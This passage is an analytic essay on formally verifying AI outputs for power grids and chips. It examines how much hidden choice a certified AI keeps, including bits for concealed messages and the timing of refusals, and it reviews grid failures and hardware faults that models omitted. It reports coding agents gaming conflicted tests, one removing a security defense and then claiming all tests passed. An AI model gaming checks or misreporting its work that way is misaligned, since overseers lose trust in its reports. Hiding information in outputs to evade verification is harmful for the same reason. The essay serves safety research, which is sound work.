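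Defenders reply that a verifier can offer guarantees that fall between certainty and a guess. It might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, or that an estimate will approach the right bound given enough computing time. This answers the complaint that the approach promises certainty, but not the complaint about the physical world, because all three proofs are still relative to a model.

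However, the Mars example is weaker evidence about residual influence than about total risk. A gust of wind or a faulty parachute would threaten the landing whatever the software did, so neither counts as an effect of the software. A certificate can leave out most of what might go wrong with a mission even when the output's own unmodeled effects are tiny. The opposite could be true of a grid, if the model covers storms and equipment failures well but omits the plant owner.

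Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the point about the physical world differently. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library with around a million users, and he favors formal verification as part of a portfolio. But he argues that a world model only shifts the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather see researchers list their worries and explain why they think each would or wouldn't be a problem. The five premises are a list of that kind, and the verifier can't establish any of the last four.

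Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that AI tools don't stay tools, because once a company releases one, somebody will ask it for the best action, written as a series of commands to a robot, and then run it in a loop. A grid company could similarly turn a planning tool into an automatic controller, and certifying each schedule wouldn't prevent that. Whether the use stays narrow would then depend on the company and its regulator, so the premise about people depends partly on the premise about institutions.

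Critics also complain that advocates use closed domains that engineers understand to argue that the approach can work, but use powerful AI in general to argue that it matters, including systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify for verification.

The defenders give no figure on this point, but they say that suitable domains are more common than people expect. They argue that securing power grids and other infrastructure would limit the damage other AI systems could do, and that many narrow applications, built with the same methods, would together cover a wide range of uses. ARIA similarly expects gatekeepers to open up commercial uses where reliability matters, beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales.

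That is a reasonable answer about value, but it makes the claim of negligible influence harder to defend. If verified systems run grids, supply chains and water networks, their small unmodeled effects can add up, and the same investors and regulators will react to many of them at once. Defenders also want verification because an AI may be able to exploit human psychology, and the premise about people is hardest to establish for an AI that can.

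### Whether the premises are enough

Suppose all the premises are true. Whether residual influence is then negligible depends on how strictly they rule out other paths.

If an output has no effect on people, markets, institutions or unmodeled equipment, then $W_x$ and $W_{x^*}$ are the same in every way that matters, and the residual influence $R$ is zero, provided that this list of paths is complete. The list may be incomplete, because neither an attacker who reads published schedules nor another company's AI that learns to anticipate them handles the output, trades on it or belongs to an institution in the usual sense.

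The premises as stated rule out only *important* paths, and small effects have to be added together. Switch the omitted variables from their state under $x^*$ to their state under $x$ one group at a time: people, then markets, then institutions, then everything else. The changes in the chance of harm along the way sum exactly to $R$, so

$$|R| \le r_{\text{people}} + r_{\text{markets}} + r_{\text{institutions}} + r_{\text{other}}$$

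where each $r$ is the largest change that switching one group can cause, whatever state the others are in.

The earlier certificate allows a 0.037% chance of a major blackout each year. If people, markets and institutions each add 0.02%, every addition is below the certified risk, but together they add 0.06%, which is well above it.

The condition about the other groups also matters. In a hypothetical case, inattentive operators add only 0.01% to the annual risk when reserves are ample, and losing the gas plant adds only 0.01% when operators are alert. When both happen, inattentive operators are running a grid with thin reserves, and the added risk is 0.2%. An engineer who studied each path while holding the others fixed would have called both unimportant.

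The premise about free choice isn't part of the sum. It limits an AI's ability to pick, from all the safe schedules, one that pushes traders or operators in a particular direction, but not the accidental effects of a schedule. If only one schedule could pass the verifier, the AI would have no choice, and that schedule might still hold the gas plant at a third of its capacity every evening.

The premise about institutions has a different weakness, because it covers only the certificate horizon. With a horizon of five minutes it is almost certainly true, since no owner closes a plant and no regulator rewrites a rule within five minutes of a schedule's release. A grid company could therefore make the premise easier to satisfy by verifying more often, without making the plant any less likely to close. To fix this, the premise would have to cover the whole period over which people count the harm.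 On a grid that period includes years of dispatches, and none of the defenders' reasons addresses how institutions respond over that time.

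## How much choice a verified output leaves to the AI

The first of the five premises is that the certificate leaves the AI little free choice. That depends on how many outputs would pass the verifier and how much the AI could achieve by picking one over another.

### Proving that only one answer is acceptable

Ammann has proposed that the verifier demand two proofs, one that the output is correct and one that no other output is. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the statement that output $x$ is acceptable. The certificate then has to establish

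$$\varphi(x) \;\wedge\; \forall y\,\big(\varphi(y) \rightarrow y = x\big)$$

With this verifier, an AI can only submit $x$ or decline to answer, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Ammann proposed this restriction as a defense against an AI that hides messages in its designs, but it would also block any other attempt to steer events by choosing among valid outputs.

Safety alone almost never singles out one schedule. If charging a battery at 100 megawatts is safe, charging it at 100.001 megawatts probably is too. So $\varphi$ needs another condition, and for dispatch the natural one is that the schedule must be the cheapest of the safe ones. This is enough to single out one schedule if, for example, every extra megawatt from a plant costs more than the last and the average of any two safe schedules is also safe. If two different schedules tied for cheapest, their average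 would be safe and would cost less than either, so neither could be the cheapest.

Real grids violate both conditions. Generators often offer blocks of power at a flat price, so two plants can tie. Many plants can't run below a minimum level, so a schedule halfway between "off" and "on" may be impossible. Solvers for on-off problems usually stop once they have shown that a schedule is within a small margin of the cheapest, and a great many schedules can fall within that margin. Chip layout is harder still, because nobody can prove that a large chip's layout is the best possible, let alone the only best one.

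Where a uniqueness proof is infeasible, Ammann would give up some rigor and put an upper bound on the entropy of the AI's choice. Neither uniqueness proofs nor entropy bounds appear in Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, so it is unclear whether anyone is developing them for grids or chips.

### Counting the bits

Entropy measures how much an observer learns, on average, from seeing which option somebody picked. If the AI picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

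$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If $N$ outputs are acceptable, the AI's choice can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or $\log_2 (N+1)$ bits if the AI may also decline. If only one output is acceptable and the AI may decline, the limit is one bit.

Suppose $2^{20}$ schedules, about a million, are acceptable for the next five minutes. Twenty batteries are enough to produce that many if each could start charging either now or a minute later without affecting cost or safety. The AI's choice among them can carry 20 bits, or 5,760 bits a day over 288 dispatches, as much as 720 characters of plain text. A uniqueness proof for every dispatch would reduce that to 288 bits a day.

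Suppose a chip layout includes 1,000 cells that can each go in either of two equally good places. If none of these places overlap, there are $2^{1000}$ equivalent layouts, so the AI's choice among them amounts to 1,000 bits. The grid AI would pass that total in a little over four hours, but the 1,000 bits in the chip's layout stay in place for as long as anyone uses the chip.

Adding up the bits matters because outputs that are harmless individually may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied this for a low-bandwidth Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions and must choose its answers from a list that people believe to be safe, such as all messages shorter than the shortest one that could do damage. If the safe length is 5 bits and a question needs 10, they argue that it would be a mistake to ask two Oracles for half the answer each,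 unless people can check and reward the first half before running the second Oracle. They also require that an Oracle's reward depend only on its next answer, because otherwise it might gain from a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination.

A dispatch AI could easily fail that condition. If its developers train it on a month's savings, the relevant choice is a month of schedules, or about 170,000 bits, no matter how short the certificate horizon is.

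### Taking the choice away

A small trusted program can remove some of the choice after the AI has finished. For the layout, it could move each of the 1,000 cells to the left-hand of its two places and send the result back to the verifier. All equivalent layouts would then become identical, and the 1,000 bits would fall to zero. But the program can only remove choices it recognizes, so if it finds 900 of the pairs, 100 bits remain. Two places on a real chip are also rarely fully equivalent, so a rigid rule will sometimes make the chip slightly slower or increase its power use.

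A fixed rule for ties between generators could be as simple as running the plant with the earlier registration date first. This takes almost no computation, and an auditor can repeat it. But the same plant then wins every tie for years, and the one that keeps losing may be the one that closes. The rule could therefore increase the residual influence of the schedules, even though it takes a choice away from the AI. Splitting the output in proportion to plant size would be fairer, but it doesn't work for plants that have to be either on or off.

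Drawing at random among the valid schedules spreads the wins around. How much of the AI's choice it removes depends on where the list comes from. If a trusted program could draw evenly from all $2^{20}$ schedules, the AI would have no say at all. Usually nobody can list them all, so the AI would have to supply a shortlist. With a shortlist of $k$ schedules and an even draw, the AI's choice can convey at most

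$$\log_2 N - \log_2 k$$

bits through the schedule that is released. For $k = 16$ that is 16 bits instead of 20, or 4,608 a day instead of 5,760. The AI has to find and certify sixteen schedules to reduce its influence by a fifth, which seems like a poor bargain.

Random choice has other drawbacks. Some schedules on the list may be slightly more expensive than the best one, and plants may have to ramp up and down just because one draw differed from the last. The random numbers must come from a source the AI can't influence, and an auditor can't reproduce the decision unless the operator has saved them.

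Dalrymple suggested getting a similar effect through training, with an objective that penalizes complicated answers and uneven sampling among equally simple ones. This would take fewer resources than certifying shortlists, but the evidence for it would come from experiments on the AI rather than a proof. A critic replied that probably no simple quantity exists that always makes a system safer when reduced, except perhaps at an extreme where the system does nothing useful.

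All of these methods limit only the choices that remain once the specification is fixed. Dalrymple's 2024 plan has AI models help write both the world model and the specification, with people auditing every change. An AI that helps write the tie-breaking rule also helps decide which schedule is the unique answer, and the one-bit limit doesn't count that contribution. The rule governs all 105,120 dispatches in a year, so one line of it could easily matter more than the choice of any single schedule.

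### One bit at peak demand

The number of bits measures how many options the AI has, not how bad the worst one is. Choosing whether to answer takes only one bit, but suppose the AI declines just before the wind drops at six, when demand is near its peak. If a backup controller takes over with plenty of reserve, the evening's power costs a little more. If the grid company has retired its old optimizer and let its experienced dispatchers go, the refusal could cause a blackout.

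The number of options does limit harm in one sense. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the chances of harm from each option, with average $\bar{p}$. The chances add up to $N\bar{p}$, so

$$\max_i\, p_i \le N\bar{p}$$

An AI with 20 bits of choice can therefore find an option at most about a million times as dangerous as a random pick. If a random pick adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a blackout, the worst option might add a 0.1% chance. With one bit, the AI can at most double the risk. For refusals, however, that limit is not reassuring, because picking at random would mean tossing a coin every five minutes to decide whether to dispatch the grid, which is already dangerous.

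The specification may not catch a harmful refusal either. As an example of a safety specification, Dalrymple's plan gives a formula that in simplified notation reads

$$P\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v)\big) < 10^{-4}$$

It limits the probability that someone is harmed who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. If declining counts as doing nothing, that probability is exactly zero for any refusal, so a refusal always passes, even if it blacks out a city. For a grid that relies on its dispatch AI, the specification would need a separate limit on refusals.

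If that limit is ten a year, the AI's freedom to choose when to refuse falls from 105,120 bits a year to about 145, the logarithm of the number of ways to place ten refusals among 105,120 dispatches. But the ten refusals could still all come on the worst evenings. Suppose, for illustration, that a refusal has a 1% chance of causing a blackout during the 100 tightest intervals of the year and is harmless otherwise. Ten refusals at random times would add about one chance in 10,000 of a blackout, while ten during the tightest intervals would add nearly one in ten, if their effects are independent.

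### Accidental and selected influence

The two cases have the same number of refusals and the same equipment, but one is about a thousand times as dangerous because something selected its refusals for their timing.

Residual influence is accidental if the process that chose the output would have been just as likely to choose it without the unmodeled effect. It is selected if the effect made the choice more likely. Selection can happen without intent, but it requires several acceptable outputs with different unmodeled effects and some way for those effects to influence which one the process chooses.

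A small simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows that an AI can still influence people by accident after its designers remove the incentive to do so. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, and rewarded it only in episodes where nobody saw its prediction, so it had nothing to gain from influencing anyone. When a prediction did become public, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company headed for a profit of 6, with a public prediction of 6, ended up with 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the hidden episodes but not in the public ones. The simulation assumed the size of the reaction, so the result isn't evidence about real markets.

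*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) provides a good physical example of selection without intent. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one using 100 of the chip's logic cells, with no clock or external timing components. An evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second tones, scored the output voltage, and bred the next generation mainly from the better scorers. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit seemed to work perfectly.

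Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found that a core of 32 was enough. Some of those had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they couldn't affect it, but holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbors. The circuit had also adapted to its surroundings. Moving it to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, and it made mistakes when the chip was hotter or colder than during the experiment.

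The search could select these effects because it scored each circuit on the real chip. A simulator that modeled only logic gates would not have included electromagnetic coupling. The search also didn't have to follow the rules of digital design. Thompson explains that designers have to avoid many of the connections it used, because digital logic is a valid model of a chip only without them. Ordinary sign-off would presumably have rejected the circuit for lacking a clock. The experiment therefore gives defenders some support, because design rules can exclude outputs that work in ways the model doesn't describe, even if ordinary chips also have unmodeled physical effects.

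Modern searches are more powerful but often get their scores from software. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. A language model proposes changes to a population of programs, a fixed evaluator scores the results, and the better programs start the next round. The system improved on the best known solutions to several problems. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical to the quality of the search's results. In their problems, the evaluator can often measure exactly what the mathematician wants, such as the number of edges in a graph.

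If a world model of a grid overstates what some lines can carry, a search for cheap schedules will tend to load those lines, because using them makes schedules look cheaper than they are. A search scored entirely inside the model can therefore select for the model's mistakes, unless the model is a sound overapproximation. The search can't select for the reactions of traders or plant owners that the model leaves out, because those reactions never change a score. This no longer holds if the AI learned about traders in its earlier training, or if its developers retrain it on results from the real grid.

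### Optimizing an objective that leaves something out

A search can worsen omitted effects that it never observes by using up something they depend on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about when this happens. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that people value, and true value $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. An AI receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes and optimizes it as far as possible.

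If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the AI could still reduce one a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

That isn't always bad, since the floor might be acceptable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. Suppose that for every level of value $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In that case, for any $u$, any continuous objective that rises with the attributes it covers, and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold for that attribute's floor. If the floor is below the threshold, full optimization eventually pushes true value down to $u$ or lower. The converse also holds, so disaster isn't guaranteed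 without compactness.

An invented example shows why the floor matters. A grid has 100 units of resources to divide between cheap power today, $a$, and reserve for later years, $b$, and the value to the public is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. An even split is worth 14.1. An AI whose objective covers only cheap power puts all 100 units there, which is worth 10. The loss can't get any larger because reserve can't fall below zero. If a certificate requires at least 36 units of reserve, the AI chooses 64 and 36, which is worth 14. The proved limit on reserve, the attribute people were worried about, prevents almost all of the loss.

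This suggests that someone who uses a solver restricted to a proved-safe set should worry only about attributes that are omitted from the specification and compete with the objective for resources. The solver can't push specified attributes below their floors, but omitted ones can fall as far as circumstances allow. The gas plant's income competes with the objective, because part of what consumers save is money that its owner loses. An operator's attention may not, since cheap schedules don't obviously use it up, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect a solver to deplete it.

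The theorem also requires the AI to optimize to the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to be bounded, so that an AI can satisfy one completely and has no reason to optimize it further. But a dispatch AI also minimizes cost, so it always has a reason to look for a cheaper schedule. A uniqueness proof that shows the output is the single cheapest safe schedule removes the AI's freedom, but makes this problem worse by guaranteeing that the schedule is at the extreme of its objective. The owner of the gas plant may do better with an AI that has a little freedom than with one that must find the cheapest schedule. In that case the objective determines the schedule, and the effect on the plant would be the same if a perfectly trustworthy solver ran the grid.

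Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the AI keeps every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in its objective is then a real gain. This is close to assuming no residual influence, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to ensure for a large set of unknown attributes. Their other remedy is for people to keep changing the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the AI wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Verifying a new schedule every five minutes isn't a substitute for changing the objective, which stays the same each time.

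### Gaps in specifications that AI systems write

No published study seems to have tested whether an optimizer limited to certified outputs will favor outputs with effects that the certificate doesn't cover. The closest evidence comes from software, where AI systems now write programs along with their specifications and proofs.

Much of the research on verified code concerns accidental gaps in specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and a prover checked. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, one routine always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The prover accepted every proof, and only tests on the larger versions exposed the mistake. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that when agents fixed real software issues, the hard part was producing a correct specification. Requiring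 an agent's code to pass a proof against the agent's own specification changed the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The number of bits of choice left to the AI depends partly on the kind of error in the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that specifications Anthropic's Claude wrote for the proof checker Lean failed mainly by misstating the relation between input and output or by leaving it too loose. A loose specification admits more outputs, so it gives the AI more choice than its designers intended. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of computer systems often omit important behaviors while allowing states that the real system never reaches. The omissions make these models unsound, and the extra states make them inefficient.

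*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) comes closer to selection. It studies coding tasks in which the written instructions contradict the tests, so no honest program can satisfy both. Agents commonly cheat on such tasks instead of reporting the conflict. In one case, an agent removed a security defense that the instructions had told it to keep, because the defense prevented the tests from passing. It then reported that all tests passed.

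SpecGuard looks for these conflicts before an agent starts work. It translates the instructions and the tests into Lean separately, then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced proofs for 51.1% of the conflicted tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. Biyani and Dvijotham note that Lean can't check whether the translations are faithful. They audited 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 to be faithful. The other eight contained valid proofs, but of statements that misrepresented the instructions or the tests.

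A certified dispatch AI would have less room to cheat than these agents had, because a proof leaves fewer gaps than a set of tests. The agents could also run the tests and see what passed, but a dispatch AI normally gets no such feedback about traders or plant owners. It would get some such feedback if the grid company retrained it on last year's actual savings.

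## Whether grid equipment and chips behave as their models say

Even when an AI has no choice over its output, the argument depends on the second premise, that the equipment responds as the world model describes. Its defenders are most confident about this premise, and engineers have spent decades refining their models of grids and chips. But investigators have documented cases in which the standard models left out important equipment behavior.

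### Solar plants that misread the frequency

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in Southern California and caused fifteen short circuits. The grid's protection cleared them normally, in less than a tenth of a second. After one fault at 11:45 that morning, the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar output, even though the fault had not cut off any solar plants and planners expected them to keep running through such brief faults.

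The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, investigated the loss. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of it to a false frequency reading. An inverter estimates the grid's frequency by following the voltage wave. A short circuit makes the wave jump, and over a very short interval a jump looks like a change in frequency. In 10 milliseconds the wave advances 216 degrees at 60 Hz and about 205 degrees at 57 Hz, so a backward jump of 11 degrees can make 60 Hz look like 57 Hz. The inverters were set to disconnect after 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below, but the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

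About 450 MW more was lost from inverters that stop supplying current when the voltage drops below 90% of normal. They took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying roughly another 100 MW shut down for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

Some of this behavior came from confusion over rules. A table in NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less. Manufacturers read this as a requirement to disconnect, and NERC recommended clarifying that the entry only permitted disconnection. The electrical code also required the plants to use inverters with a safety listing. The tests for that listing followed a standard for small generators on local distribution lines, and that standard conflicted with NERC's.

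As the main repair, one manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed that inverters should wait five seconds before disconnecting on low frequency. The response to low voltage was harder to change. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement.

Once engineers knew what to look for, they found that eleven such events had occurred in the area between August 2016 and May 2017, with losses from 30 to 1,178 MW. NERC warns that there may have been more. The control room received a measurement only about every four seconds, so an inverter could stop and restart between measurements without anyone noticing. A runtime monitor that relied on those measurements would also miss such events.

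The short circuits were an outside disturbance, caused by a wildfire and not by the dispatch schedule, but the schedule influences how much solar power is at risk when a short circuit happens. After the first loss, three plants kept 400 MW off the grid until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to cut output. NERC thinks the later losses that afternoon might otherwise have been larger. A verifier whose model lacked the false readings would have rated running those plants and leaving them off as equally safe.

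The delay largely ended the false readings, but solar plants kept dropping out for other reasons. Another California fire led to the loss described in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). In May 2021 a fault in Texas cut output by more than 1,100 MW at plants up to 200 miles away, an event NERC (2021) called the Odessa Disturbance. A second one in 2022 involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants, according to *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* by ESIG, an association of grid engineers. ESIG says NERC's investigations repeatedly found that neither the plants' models nor the reliability studies adequately captured how the plants would respond to a fault. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four more events between March and June 2024, eight years after the Blue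 Cut fire. One of them was a loss of 1,046 MW.

### Data centers that count voltage dips

Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not of equally large consumers. On July 10, 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-center demand at once. Stradford (2025) places the event in Virginia.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the loss to two automatic rules that worked badly together. A lightning arrester failed on a transmission line. The line's controls were set to try reconnecting it three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centers were set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and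 about 1,260 MW dropped off then and stayed off for hours.

The grid kept operating as frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage peaked at 7% above normal. Operators switched off some capacitor banks to lower the voltage. NERC recommended that grid companies require models of how large consumers respond to disturbances and consider those responses when configuring automatic reconnection.

That repair is still under way. Planning studies failed to predict numerous losses of this kind after 2022, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC surveyed the industry and found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risk, as quoted in Industrial Info Resources' *NERC Issues Heightened Alert over Data Center Loads on US Power System*. In May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies,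 Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert that lists essential actions for the industry.

An ordinary dispatch schedule probably couldn't have caused this event, because it doesn't determine how a line reconnects. An AI that optimized the reconnection settings could have caused it. A verifier might prove that the AI's settings protect every line and transformer the grid company owns, without accounting for the counting rule in equipment that somebody else owns.

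### The Iberian blackout

Equipment outside the grid company's network also mattered in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports the findings of a 49-member expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel found no single cause, but the central problem was voltage.

Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering any energy on balance. Equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so a plant that produced less also absorbed less. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate the effect for plants with a power factor of 0.98:

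$$\Delta Q = \tan(\arccos 0.98) \times 500 \approx 100 \text{ Mvar}$$

where Mvar is the unit of reactive power. Voltage rose, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself. That removed 355 MW of generation and another 165 Mvar of absorption, which raised the voltage further. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and then 928 MW across several provinces. Within half a minute of the Granada trip, the peninsula had separated from the rest of Europe. Digital Substation puts the total loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, almost ninety times the generation lost at Granada.

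Just before the Granada trip, the voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below both the normal European limit of 420 kV and Spain's limit of 435 kV. Albustami and Taha explain that the relays that disconnected plants often measured voltage elsewhere, such as inside the plant or on the lower-voltage side of a transformer. Standard contingency checks compute steady voltages on the transmission network after a failure and leave out those relays. A verifier that relied only on such a check could have approved the schedule.

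Some plants' relays also broke the rules by tripping below the required voltage limits or by disconnecting instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Even correct settings allowed little voltage rise before a plant could disconnect, because the rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Several large conventional generators also failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. A model built from the grid code would have been wrong about both the relays and these generators.

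Experts emphasize different causes of the blackout. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes it directly to overlooked interactions between power oscillations and voltage stability. In the half hour before the blackout, operators had damped oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasizes that unusually few large generators that could control voltage were running. It also notes that overvoltage had frequently disconnected plants and customers in the past. Engineers could therefore have used existing evidence of the omitted behavior to correct their models before the blackout.

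Of the three grid cases, this one has the clearest way for an AI output to start a failure. ENTSO-E notes that fast changes in the power targets of these renewable plants cause fast changes in voltage, sometimes comparable to those from switching a piece of equipment. A dispatch schedule changes these targets. On a grid in that condition, a schedule that reduced the power of several solar plants in the same minute could plausibly start a cascade, even if it kept every modeled voltage within limits.

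A runtime monitor would have detected the voltage rise. But the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and only equipment with fast, automatic voltage control could have limited the rise. A backup controller would have needed enough of that equipment already running.

### A stability proof that failed on fast dynamics

The blackout had too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one omission. A famous counterexample from control theory is small enough to work through. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein published it in 1985 in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Theorists had recently proved that several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run, were stable.

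The model of the equipment is

$$\dot{y} = -y + 2u$$

where $u$ is the control signal and $y$ is the output. The controller sets $u = k_r r - k_y y$, where $r$ is the target signal, and keeps adjusting the gains $k_r$ and $k_y$ to reduce the error. In this model the feedback loop is stable for any fixed $k_y$ above $-0.5$, however large. The ideal value in the example is 1.

Rohrs and co-authors then assumed that the real equipment also has a fast lag, which multiplies its response by $229/(s^2 + 30s + 229)$ in the notation of control theory. For a signal that varies at 1 radian per second, the lag changes the amplitude by less than half a percent, so an engineer who tested the equipment with slow signals would hardly notice it. With the lag included, the loop's behavior depends on the roots of

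$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k_y = 0$$

A standard test shows that disturbances die out only if $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k_y$, so $k_y$ must stay below about 17. At that limit, the loop oscillates at $\sqrt{259}$, or about 16.1 radians per second.

In simulation, Rohrs and co-authors gave the controller a target that included an oscillation at that frequency. The lag made the output move in the opposite direction to the control signal, so the adjustment rule increased the feedback gain. The gain drifted past the limit and the system became unstable. A small, persistent disturbance could cause the same drift even with a constant target. The stability proof was still correct for the original model.

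In this example the trigger can be the target signal, which is the closest equivalent of a dispatch instruction. A target that changes every five minutes is too slow to excite dynamics like these. But some grid operators also send batteries and power plants small corrections every few seconds, and a certificate for those corrections would need a model that includes faster behavior.

Control theorists repaired the method, for example by capping the gains or steadily pulling them back toward chosen values. Later proofs cover any equipment whose omitted dynamics are small enough in a precise sense. Defenders have this kind of sound overapproximation in mind.

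### Memory cells that disturb their neighbors

Programmers and most computer models assume that reading one location in memory doesn't change another. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes it about every 64 milliseconds. Neighboring rows of cells are so close together that activating one row many times can drain charge from the next and flip a bit, an effect called Rowhammer.

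In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. As few as 139,000 accesses were enough, and a program can make that many between two refreshes. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. By 2020, another team had found chips that needed fewer than 10,000 accesses.

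Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. Researchers then found access patterns that those circuits missed. In 2022 a search for such patterns produced errors in all 40 modules tested, which came from a generation of memory advertised as protected. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack on the newer DDR5 memory. It flipped bits in all 15 modules tested, all made by SK Hynix, and in one demonstration gave an ordinary program full control of a computer in 109 seconds. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the computer by about 8%. A more thorough fix, offered in a 2024 revision of the memory standard, counts how often each row is activated.

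Ordinary programs rarely access memory in such patterns, so an AI output is unlikely to trigger Rowhammer by accident. But a search that tries many patterns on real hardware can find them, as these researchers did. If an AI's output is a program, a proof of its correctness normally assumes that memory works. The verifier's own computer also needs reliable memory, which is a good reason not to run an untrusted AI on the same machine.

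### Neighboring wires and secret keys

When a chip handles secrets, the layout itself can be the trigger. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and an attacker who measures this variation can sometimes work out an encryption key. Engineers defend against this with masking, which splits each secret bit $s$ into two shares. One share is a random bit, $s_1 = q$. The other is $s_2 = s \oplus q$, which equals $q$ if $s$ is 0 and the opposite of $q$ if $s$ is 1. Neither share alone reveals anything about $s$.

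Security proofs for masking assume that the power consumption is a sum of separate contributions, such as $a s_1 + b s_2$. Its average over the random bit is $(a+b)/2$ whatever the secret is. But if the wires that carry the shares affect each other electrically, the power can also include a term $c s_1 s_2$. When $s = 0$, the shares are equal and their product averages one half. When $s = 1$, they differ and the product is always zero. The average power then differs by

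$$E[L \mid s=0] - E[L \mid s=1] = \frac{c}{2}$$

where $L$ is the measured power, so an attacker can recover the secret by averaging enough measurements. If the difference is only a hundredth of the random noise, the usual statistical test for leaks would need about 400,000 measurements of each case to detect it. Automated equipment can collect that many.

Thomas De Cnudde and colleagues tested this on a reconfigurable chip in *Does Coupling Affect the Security of Masked Implementations?* (2017). They placed the circuits for different shares close together and measured the chip's power use. The placement changed how much leaked, although they called the leak only possibly exploitable. In a 2018 follow-up, De Cnudde and two co-authors argued that the assumption of separate contributions had failed. Thompson suspected interactions of this kind in his evolved circuit too.

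The field had revised its model before. Early proofs of masking ignored glitches, the brief false signals that appear while logic gates settle. In 2005 researchers exploited glitches to extract keys from masked chips, and others then designed masking schemes whose proofs accounted for glitches. De Cnudde and colleagues used one of these later schemes.

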